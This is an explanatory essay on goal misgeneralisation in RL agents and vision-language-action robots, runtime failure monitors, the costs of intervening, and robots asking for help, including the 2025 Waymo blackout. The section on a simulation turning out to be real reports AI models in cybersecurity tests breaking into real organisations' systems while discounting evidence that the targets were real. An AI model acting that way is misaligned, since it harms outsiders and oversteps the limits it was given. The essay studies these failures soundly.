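*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes between trained systems that break in unfamiliar conditions and those that competently pursue the wrong objective. Mikulik therefore suggested rating robustness on two axes, capabilities and alignment. He pointed out that more robustness is not always better, because if a system has the wrong objective in a new situation, total confusion may be preferable to competence. He also acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes.

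The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) support the view that an agent's skills can hold further from its training than its alignment does. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* conjectured that an agent too far from its training to be aligned would also be too far from it to act intelligently, which would make competent pursuit of the wrong task very rare. Another contributor doubted this, because the regularities that an agent's skills depend on might hold further from training than the ones its alignment depends on.

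### The coin at the end of the level

The researchers used CoinRun, the video game from the tests of policy entropy. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

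Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The training levels already varied a lot, but almost none of that variation separated the coin from the end of the level.

The description "ran to the end" fits at least two wrong goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To separate them, the researchers built levels with a wall that the character could walk through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the agent's behaviour and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

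In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, but the reward had never distinguished the two.

### Goal-seeker or device

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition asks which of two explanations makes the agent's behaviour more probable. Let τ be the path that the agent takes in a run:

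p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without pursuing a goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its runs, p_agent is higher than p_device.

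The researchers checked this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. A smaller number in the middle columns means the path is more probable under that explanation.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual square; the path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; the path leads to the old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
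| Random wandering until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goal moved; the path leads to the new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The gap of 15.9 in the second row means goal-seeking makes the path about eight million times more probable. The researchers generated all four kinds of path with simple rules instead of training policies, so the check only shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in complex environments.

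The idea is still useful for a robot arm, though nobody could list all its possible goals. If the arm moves to the left of the sink once, it might be replaying a stored motion. If it gets there from many starting poses and around new obstacles, a single goal explains every run, while treating the arm as a device would require a separate rule for each.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that needs no weights. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts optimally for the training objective U in all the training conditions, but in new conditions acts optimally for some other objective Ũ and very badly for U. The definition is clean enough to prove theorems with, but very strict. An arm that drops one carrot in ten during training isn't optimal, so it wouldn't count as misgeneralising, however reliably it went to the wrong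 place in new conditions.

### Why training cannot settle the goal

Suppose the plate was on the left of the sink in every training run. "Put it on the plate" and "put it on the left" then earn the same reward, and further training under those conditions does not favour either. Friedl and colleagues call it goal-environment ambiguity when two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training condition. They prove that if a training procedure could return any policy that is optimal in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere.

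The theorem shows only that the arm may learn a substitute goal. Which goal it learns depends on what is easier to learn with that network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. A fixed location is plausibly a simpler feature than the appearance of a plate.

Imitation learning has the same problem. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) points out that the demonstrations for one instruction usually follow a narrow family of movements. A policy can then fit the data by looking up the movement that goes with the instruction, without locating the object.

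A few counterexamples in training may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. If the plate stood on the right in 1% of training runs, an arm that always went left would lose at most one percentage point of success, so training that stops within a point of the best achievable score could leave this behaviour uncorrected. More generally, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that ordinary training can return a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal if α ≤ ε, where α is the share of training situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour and ε is the shortfall that training tolerates.

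Their remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. With regret G now measured for a whole policy π in a situation θ, not for a single action, training looks for the policy that minimises the largest regret:

min over π of max over θ of G(π; θ)

An arm that always goes left has its largest regret when the plate is on the right. An adversary, a program that picks training situations to maximise regret, will therefore keep putting the plate on the right until the arm learns to go there. If training gets within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret, the policy is within ε of optimal on every mix of the situations considered.

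With random sampling, agents in two of the three maze environments pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes separated the two goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. In the environment where cheese usually sat in one corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest version, which was given the best possible score for each maze, succeeded in all three environments even when only one training maze in 100,000 separated the goals. Without that score, the same method had to estimate it from what the agent had achieved, and so did worse than random sampling in the hardest environment.

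The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to name the wrong goal in advance. But the simulator must be able to put the plate on the right, and the reward must still be correct when the plate is there. When no training maze separated the goals, the method could succeed only if the maze-editing program could create some that did.

Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to imitation by adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. On a real arm, with the total held at 400 demonstrations, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. The new scenes also have to look different to the policy. An early version mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

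### Making the candidate goals disagree

Moving the plate to the right shows which goal a finished arm has only if the tester also checks that the arm's skills survive the move and scores both goals. These invented results from 20 attempts show why:

| Policy | Carrot on the plate (right) | Carrot on the left | Dropped or elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1 | 1 | The intended goal |
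| B | 1 | 18 | 1 | "Put it on the left" |
| C | 1 | 2 | 17 | Lost skill |

If the tester recorded only successes, B and C would both score 5%. More demonstrations of grasping might help C, but they would not help B if the plate was still always on the left.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) scored VLAs this way in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They kept the simulated scenes from LIBERO, the benchmark on which LIBERO-Plus is based, and gave the models new instructions that could be carried out in those scenes. They counted how often each model completed the new task and how often it completed the old one.

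| Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the scene's training task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The second column shows OpenVLA-OFT competently doing the wrong task, although it looks broken from the first column alone. In one group of tasks, removing the object that belonged to the training task raised the models' average success on the requested task from 20% to 40%.

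High scores on the original tasks can hide a policy's failure to follow instructions. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the standard LIBERO tasks, because most scenes show which task the robot is meant to do. On the ten tasks that share a single scene, its success rate was 10.0%. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated humanoid. A model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that success can't establish whether a policy follows its instruction or guesses the task from the scene. Its tests keep the scene fixed and change the instruction, using other valid targets, arbitrary nouns or unrelated sentences.

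The procedure can only test goals that somebody has thought of. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one that few people would have guessed. In a coffee-making task with new combinations of position and colour, the model GR00T-N1.6 scored 100% on instructions about position and 5% on instructions about colour. It had apparently linked the word "red" to a downward movement, whatever was in front of it. A tester who only moved the red object sideways might not have noticed this link.

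Moving the plate has the same weakness. If the arm puts the carrot on the plate wherever the plate stands, that rules out "put it on the left" but not "put it on the nearest white thing". Varying many features at random and checking which ones predict where the carrot ends up would cover more possibilities, but someone still has to choose the features.

### LIBERO-PRO and the memorised movement

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, introduced the benchmark of that name and tested three models on it, with 50 attempts per task. These are the average success rates on the ten tasks that share a scene:

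| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Object's appearance or size | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Wording of the instruction | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Surroundings | 98% | 39% | 46% |
| Positions of objects | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Task requested | 0% | 0% | at most 2% |

With the objects moved, π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of attempts on four of the ten tasks and in none on the other six, so its 38% average does not describe its performance on any single task.

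Zhou and colleagues also tried changes that should have stopped the robot from doing its usual task. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot made the same movement and picked up the tin. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, it put the salad dressing in the basket as before. They concluded that the models had memorised sequences of actions and layouts. The high scores for new wording are therefore less impressive, since a policy that ignores the instruction is unaffected by a paraphrase.

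The original scores, including the zeros for changed tasks, may partly reflect a fault in how the benchmark delivers instructions to the model. Chen and colleagues corrected the delivery and still found a drop of at least 42 percentage points for moved objects and for changed tasks.

### A wrong goal, or no goal?

If the arm only replays a stored movement, it is more like a device than an agent pursuing a goal, and "wrong goal" is a misleading description. A success rate of zero can't show whether an arm is replaying a movement or pursuing the wrong goal. Later experiments looked at what the arms did instead of the trained task.

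Chen and colleagues labelled 381 runs of π0.5 under altered conditions. In 69%, the robot followed a familiar behaviour, usually the scene's original task but sometimes another task from training or a mixture. In 27%, it did roughly what the new situation required. In the remaining 4%, it moved incoherently, so outright loss of skill was rare. The labels depend on human judgement, but a second person who labelled 117 of the runs mostly agreed about which ones followed a familiar behaviour.

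The researchers then tested whether the familiar behaviour was a fixed movement. They swapped the requested object with another, then shifted the one now in its usual place. In all nine such runs, the arm adjusted to the shift and went after the wrong object. It was aiming at whatever stood roughly where the requested object used to be, which a recording of joint angles would not have shown.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that the wrong target differs between models. They tested six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, three models went to the place the scene's original task required. The π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. The instruction strongly affected where these models went, but it led them to a remembered place rather than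 to the object in the image.

The same researchers blocked connections inside π0.5 to compare two routes by which the instruction influences the action, one through the network's processing of the image and one direct. When the target was moved, the unmodified model reached it in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes directed the robot to the same place. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised success on a larger set of moved-object tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%.

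Part of π0.5's network steers towards the requested object and another part steers towards its old position. The second usually determines where the arm goes, but it would be too simple to say that π0.5 has the wrong goal. CoinRun's agent was similar, with one part favouring the wall and another favouring movement to the right. "Goal misgeneralisation" fairly describes the behaviour, since the skill survives and the arm tracks a target, but it doesn't imply that the robot contains a single stored objective. These experiments also haven't shown a VLA planning its way around a new obstacle to reach the wrong place, which would be much stronger evidence of a goal.

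### Forbidden tasks performed well

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". OpenVLA performed the forbidden task in 95 of 120 simulated runs (79%) and stalled in the rest. It completed 78% of tasks when given the plain instruction, so the word "not" had no detectable effect on its behaviour. Its fine-tuning data contained no instructions with a negation.

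A robot that competently does the one thing it was asked not to do has been described as an embodied case of goal misgeneralisation. It could also be called a failure to understand language. Either way, the operator has the same problem, because most monitors find nothing wrong with a competent run. A detector based on the policy's uncertainty flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs, and one that estimated the chance of success flagged 7%. A progress monitor that compares the video with the usual task would rate such a run as going well.

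Srivastava and Aqlan also trained a small classifier to identify the robot's current task from OpenVLA's internal features, then compared the result with what the instruction allowed. When the instruction contained a prohibition, this method flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did something forbidden, but also all 25 in which it did not, so it was no better than searching the instruction for the word "not".

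When the operator changed the instruction partway through a run, the robot followed the new instruction in only 35% of 285 runs. It stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23, so most of these failures were losses of skill. *RoboThink* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that a policy can follow a corrected instruction only from familiar states, not from the middle of the wrong task. The classifier was more useful in this setting. For any given pair of tasks, it separated runs that ignored the change from runs that followed it with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.59 for the uncertainty detector. A classifier that used only the camera image and the instruction did about as well (0.87), so a monitor of this kind may not need access to the policy's internals.

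A detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss wrong goals too. In the forum discussion, one contributor proposed shutting down a factory robot whenever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct the robot's surroundings, as might happen if the robot opened an emergency exit onto bright daylight. Another replied that the autoencoder might accurately reconstruct a new machine on the factory floor, even if that machine led the robot to pursue the wrong goal. Moving a plate to the other side of the sink changes the image even less, so the detector might miss that as well.

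### When a simulation turns out to be real

The same questions arise for software agents. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional scenario and was told it had no internet access. A configuration error gave the models access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. They kept to the assigned exercise throughout, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything.

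In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased, because the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real. Researchers reran the most serious incident from several points with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made that model much less likely to proceed.

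Of the five definitions of departure compared earlier, the incidents most clearly fit the cost definition, if cost includes harm to outsiders. They may also fit the rarity definition, because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. However, such exercises may still have appeared in the training data.

The goal definition partly fits this case. Let R be "find the information without harming outsiders" and R′ be "find the information". In a sealed test, R and R′ call for the same behaviour because there are no outsiders to harm. With the open connection, they called for different behaviour, and the models pursued R′. In a simulated reconstruction, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after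 stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their runs don't clearly show whether they were pursuing R or R′.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness, so it may be better described as a missing limit than as a rival goal. A robot could acquire the same fault through ordinary training. If an arm learns to carry carrots in an empty test cell, "reach the plate" and "reach the plate without hitting anyone" earn the same reward. Before the arm goes into a kitchen, a tester should put a dummy hand in its path.

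## Deciding whether to intervene

A runtime monitor can warn an operator that a robot is likely to fail, but someone still has to decide how to respond. Intervening has drawbacks even when the alarm is right, and it can ruin a run that would have succeeded. An alarm's value therefore depends on which responses are available at the time and how bad the failure would be.

### Five responses and their costs

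| Response | Example at the sink | Cost if the run would have succeeded | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keep carrying the carrot | None | The failure goes ahead |
| Run a recovery routine | Open the gripper, back away and try again | A few seconds, and perhaps a good grasp | The routine makes things worse |
| Stop and reset | Put everything back and start again | The reset and a whole new attempt | The new attempt fails in the same way |
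| Call a person | Hold still until someone answers | That person's time and attention | Nobody answers soon enough |
| Stop safely | Put the carrot down and end the task | The task itself | This is a bad place or moment to stop |

An arm bolted to a counter can usually stop without harm, but many robots can't. A walking humanoid balances by constantly making small corrections, so cutting power to its motors mid-step makes it fall, perhaps onto a nearby child. It has to finish the step and lower itself before the power is cut. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a collision or block an ambulance. Stopping even the fixed arm can be dangerous if it is holding a pan of hot oil, or if its gripper opens when the power goes off.

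A safe stop is therefore itself a task that a robot can fail. A routine that uses the camera to find a clear spot for the pan won't work if the camera has broken. *ActFovea* chooses its response according to the fault. When images arrive late or partly covered, its safeguard tries to correct them. When the same old image keeps arriving, it brings the arm to a controlled halt instead, which it did in every simulated trial of this fault. The paper argues that stopping for every disturbance would interrupt sound behaviour, while always attempting recovery would keep the robot moving after it had lost any reliable view of the scene.

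### Which failures were still recoverable

To find out whether a response would have helped, a researcher needs to try it and its alternatives from exactly the same moment, which is possible in a simulator but impossible on a real robot. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks from LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. It saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, then tried two responses from each saved point.

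From each saved point in a run, the researchers either let the policy continue or used a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm pauses, lowers and releases anything it is gripping, and backs away before the policy takes over again. They repeated each response at least four times per saved point, adding small random errors to the policy's movements. The study covers 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 trials started from the saved points.

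They call a state s recoverable if at least one available response a is likely enough to succeed in the time left:

max over a of Pr(success in the time left | s, a) ≥ 0.5

If the robot's only response is to continue, this is the competence set from earlier with q = 0.5 and a deadline. Adding a response can therefore enlarge the set of states the robot can cope with, even without retraining the policy.

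| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable at some point by continuing | Recoverable at some point by the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noisy movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noisier movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable by at least one of the two responses. The routine more than doubled the number of recoverable failures there, but it did harm in the last two rows. A plausible reason is that a policy hampered only by noisy movements can often correct itself, so backing away wastes time and progress. Like the policy, a recovery routine needs testing in the conditions where the robot will use it.

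In 52 of the 66 failures, continuing was unlikely to succeed from any saved point. This suggests that the policy couldn't handle the altered scene almost from the start, and that the failure didn't come from a single chance error.

Where continuing could have worked, the last chance came at a median of step 44 of a possible 220, compared with step 64 for the routine. In runs where the robot later dropped an object, the last chance to succeed by continuing came a median of 34 steps before the drop. A simple monitor that counts the steps since the gripper last made progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average. But lateness alone doesn't prove that a monitor is bad, because alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

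### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a doomed run early saves time, but stopping a good run wastes a reset and a new attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it costs more than it saves. They use one reset as the unit of cost, and each step of a run costs c. The other quantities are:

- p, the share of attempts that fail, and d, the share of those failures that the monitor catches
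- T_f, the step at which a failed run would end, and t_d, the step at which the monitor catches it
- T_s, the step at which a falsely stopped run would have succeeded, and t_fa, the step at which the false alarm stops it
- C, the average total cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes, including failed attempts and their resets.

A failed run needs a reset and a new attempt with or without the monitor, so catching it early saves only the remaining steps. The average saving per attempt is

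p × d × c(T_f − t_d).

A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt but saves the last few steps of the run it interrupted. If f is the false-alarm rate, the average loss per attempt is

(1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)].

The monitor breaks even when the saving equals the loss, which gives

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)].

Suppose 10% of runs fail and the monitor catches all of them. Each step carries a penalty of 0.002. Failed runs would end at step 220 without the monitor, which stops them at step 120. Successful runs end at step 120, and false alarms come at step 100.

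A successful run costs 120 × 0.002 = 0.24. A failed run costs 0.44 for its steps and 1 for the reset, or 1.44 in total. There is one failure for every nine successes, so C = 0.24 + 1.44/9 = 0.40. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches 100 failures and saves 0.2 on each, or the cost of 20 resets in total. Each false alarm costs 1 + 0.40 − 0.04 = 1.36. The saving therefore offsets about 15 false alarms among the 900 successful runs, so the monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%.

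This false-alarm target is much stricter than the 5% or 10% that researchers often choose for failure monitors, so it takes more data to guarantee. The conformal method described earlier needs about 60 successful calibration runs to do so.

### Accurate monitors that raised costs

In RESCUE's tests on altered scenes, the margin for false alarms was just as small. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0–3.3%, even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step. For the progress monitor, which caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, the limit was 1.0% because its alarms came so late. The researchers had set its threshold for a 5% rate, but the actual rate on new runs was 7.25%.

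The next table shows how many extra resets OpenVLA-OFT needed per completed task when every alarm led to a reset. Without intervention, it needed about 0.30 resets per completed task.

| Rule for stopping | Extra cost per completed task |
|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 |
| Stop at step 168, whatever is happening | 0.004 |
| Jerky movements | 0.056 |
| Steps since progress | 0.084 |
| Learned failure detector modelled on *SAFE* | 0.499 |

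The learned detector ranked failures well, but it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs, far above its 5% target. The timer, which uses no information about the robot, did the least damage. (Its extra cost is too small to distinguish from zero.)

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also compared these results with ordinary performance measures. On five measures of accuracy and timing, the monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in all 15 comparisons of cost they did no better than never intervening. One reason for the difference is the timing effect described earlier. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, so counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 1. When the researchers used only the progress monitor's scores from the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

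Responding to alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. But no monitor clearly did better than never intervening in the altered scenes. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs.

Monitoring can still be useful. When noise made OpenVLA-OFT fail in 34% of runs, the learned detector saved time in some tests. More failures mean more chances to save time, so a monitor that isn't worth acting on in a familiar kitchen may be after a shift that causes more failures.

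The cost model may also overstate the value of a reset in a home, because it assumes that the next attempt is a fresh draw from the whole mix of tasks and scenes. If an arm fails because of a new lamp, the lamp will still be there after the reset, and the arm will probably fail again. After two or three such failures, calling a person makes more sense than another reset.

### Adding the cost of damage

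The larger omission is damage. Every failed run ended in a timeout, so an early alarm could save only time, but a robot that spills tea on someone does harm that a reset cannot undo.

Suppose, for illustration, that each uncaught failure also causes damage worth 5 resets, which stopping at step 120 avoids. RESCUE does not include this damage term. The saving per caught failure rises from 0.2 to 5.2 resets. The average loss per task completed without intervention rises to C = 0.24 + 6.44/9 ≈ 0.96, so each false alarm now adds a loss of 1.92. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor saves 520 resets, enough to offset about 271 false alarms among 900 successful runs, so the break-even false-alarm rate rises from 1.6% to about 30%.

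The result depends on the alarm coming before the damage. If half the alarms come after the cup has tipped over, the average saving per caught failure is only 2.7, and the break-even rate falls to about 16%. An engineer should measure alarm times relative to the moment of harm, not the end of the run.

The same monitor could be a nuisance on a robot that moves carrots but well worth having on one that carries tea, so a single threshold for all of a household robot's tasks is probably a mistake.

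### Asking a person

Calling a person is often the best response when the robot has no good routine of its own, but people have other things to do. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, express the burden on a supervisor as

burden = number of interventions × (time lost in switching + length of each intervention).

If each switch of attention adds 30 steps to the person's burden, two interventions of 10 steps each create a burden of 80 steps, while a single intervention of 20 steps creates one of 50. Keeping the person in control until the robot is well clear of trouble is therefore better than handing back control quickly and asking again.

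One method, which builds on DAgger, has the robot request help when a state is either unfamiliar or risky. It measures unfamiliarity by how much several copies of the policy disagree, and risk by a learned estimate of the chance of failure. It uses both because some risky moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg, are familiar. The supervisor sets a limit on requests, such as 1% of steps, and the program sets the threshold for each measure at the level that only 1% of past states exceeded.

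In a simulated ring-and-peg task, a robot that could ask for help when it was in an unfamiliar situation or predicted failure succeeded in all 20 runs. A version that asked only when it predicted failure succeeded in 12 of 20, and one that asked only in unfamiliar situations succeeded in 18 of 20. Each version had also learned from the help it received during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the requests themselves. It still supports treating unfamiliarity and predicted failure as separate reasons to ask.

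Ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best method, and the participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. The participants also had to intervene less often.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small network to decide when a robot should ask for help, based on how uncertain its vision-language-action (VLA) model was about each part of its planned movement. One version learned from an expert's judgement of every step, and the other learned only from whether each run succeeded. The first asked for help earlier in failed runs, but it made 0.71 unnecessary requests per successful run, compared with 0.12 for the second.

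When the researchers moved the objects and added unfamiliar ones, the first version's accuracy fell from 89% to 76%, mainly because it asked for help too often. A conformal threshold on overall uncertainty was only 45% accurate, apparently because it asked for help at almost every step. A robot in a new home would probably also ask too often, and its owner would soon learn to ignore its requests.

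A request is also wasted if the person can't help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a program on records of past missions to request help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's advice was likely to work. They tested it with 20 people, who each checked photographs while supervising a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. They compared the program with a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever the robot stayed still or found nothing new for several seconds.

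| Average per ten-minute session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned requests didn't make participants trust the robot more or rate its alerts as more useful. Jiang and colleagues also checked that help made a difference, using much the same method as RESCUE. They replayed 40 simulated moments with and without a person's intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more when the person intervened.

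A robot exploring an empty field can sensibly stay silent when help is unlikely to work. Staying silent would be dangerous for a robot holding hot tea, which should stop safely if nobody can help.

The wording of the request matters too. For example, "Please move the cup" is ambiguous if there are two cups on the counter. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot chose the words most likely to make the listener take the right action.

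### When hundreds of cars ask at once

These studies involved at most three robots per person, and the robots mostly had problems at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

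Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that the regulator's rules count as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights.

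These figures don't show how long the stops lasted, so a two-minute delay counts the same as a forty-minute one. The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), is less flattering. It describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way, and a fire engine that another car delayed on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

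In its first account, Waymo also claimed that pausing the service and parking the cars kept them from obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery effort. This is hard to accept in full, because the city's records show that reports of trouble with driverless cars were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. But SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

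Such a system can back up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 cars share 40 remote workers, who each need half a minute per request. Together they can answer 80 requests a minute, or one per car every ten minutes. If each car needs help after 20 minutes of driving, there is almost no queue. If a power cut reduces that driving time to 8 minutes, each car waits about 2 minutes per request, because the workers can still help it only once every ten minutes. If the driving time falls to 4 minutes, the wait rises to 6, and 480 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment.

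Waiting for confirmation is a cautious choice for one car at one junction, but it became hazardous because hundreds of cars did it in the same streets at the same time. A help budget based on past data gives no protection against this, because a state that used to be in the rarest 1% can suddenly occur at every junction.

Waymo's remedies deal with the fleet as a whole. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark an area as without power so that cars there send fewer requests. This is sensible for power cuts, but other events can still strand many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis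 get stuck* that several more blocked traffic in November because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

Five days later, Waymo suspended its whole San Francisco service before the next storms arrived, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). This may be the most practical use of departure from normal conditions. The company could act on the weather forecast without an anomaly score, and keeping a car in its depot is much safer than stopping it in a flooded street.

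### A decision procedure

The choice between responses can be written as a comparison of expected costs. For each response a, add its own cost to the harm it may fail to prevent:

expected cost of a = cost of carrying out a + Pr(failure | a) × cost of failure

Suppose a monitor estimates a 20% chance of failure if the arm continues. The losses in the table are invented and measured in resets. A failed carrot run counts as 1.4 resets, which covers the reset and a new attempt, and spilling hot tea near a person counts as 100.

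| Response | Its own cost | Chance of failure | Expected cost, carrot | Expected cost, tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 20% | 0.28 | 20 |
| Recovery routine | 0.2 | 10% | 0.34 | 10.2 |
| Put the load down and start again | 1.4 | 5% | 1.47 | 6.4 |
| Hold still and call a person | 3 | 2% | 3.03 | 5.0 |

The arm should carry on with the carrot but call a person about the tea. If nobody answers, it should put the cup down.

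Unfamiliarity affects the decision through the failure probabilities. A failure estimate is most reliable in states like those the monitor learned from, which is why Hoque and colleagues trust their risk score only in familiar states. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it is prudent to assume the true chances of failure could be higher, say two and a half times as high. The expected loss for the carrot would then be 0.70 for continuing and 0.55 for the recovery routine, so the arm should back away and try again, but unfamiliarity alone wouldn't justify stopping.

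In practice, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Before deployment, list the responses the robot can carry out at each stage of each task. Test them all, including the safe stop, in altered conditions as well as familiar ones.
2. Set the cost of failure separately for each task, and include harm to bystanders. Some hazards, such as a hand in the robot's path, should trigger a protective response whatever the monitor's score.
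3. When an alarm comes, estimate the chance of failure under each available response. If the state is unfamiliar, use more pessimistic estimates.
4. Choose the response with the lowest expected cost. If it depends on a person, set a time limit and a fallback.
5. For a fleet, track the total number of help requests, and reduce or pause the service before they exceed what the staff can answer.
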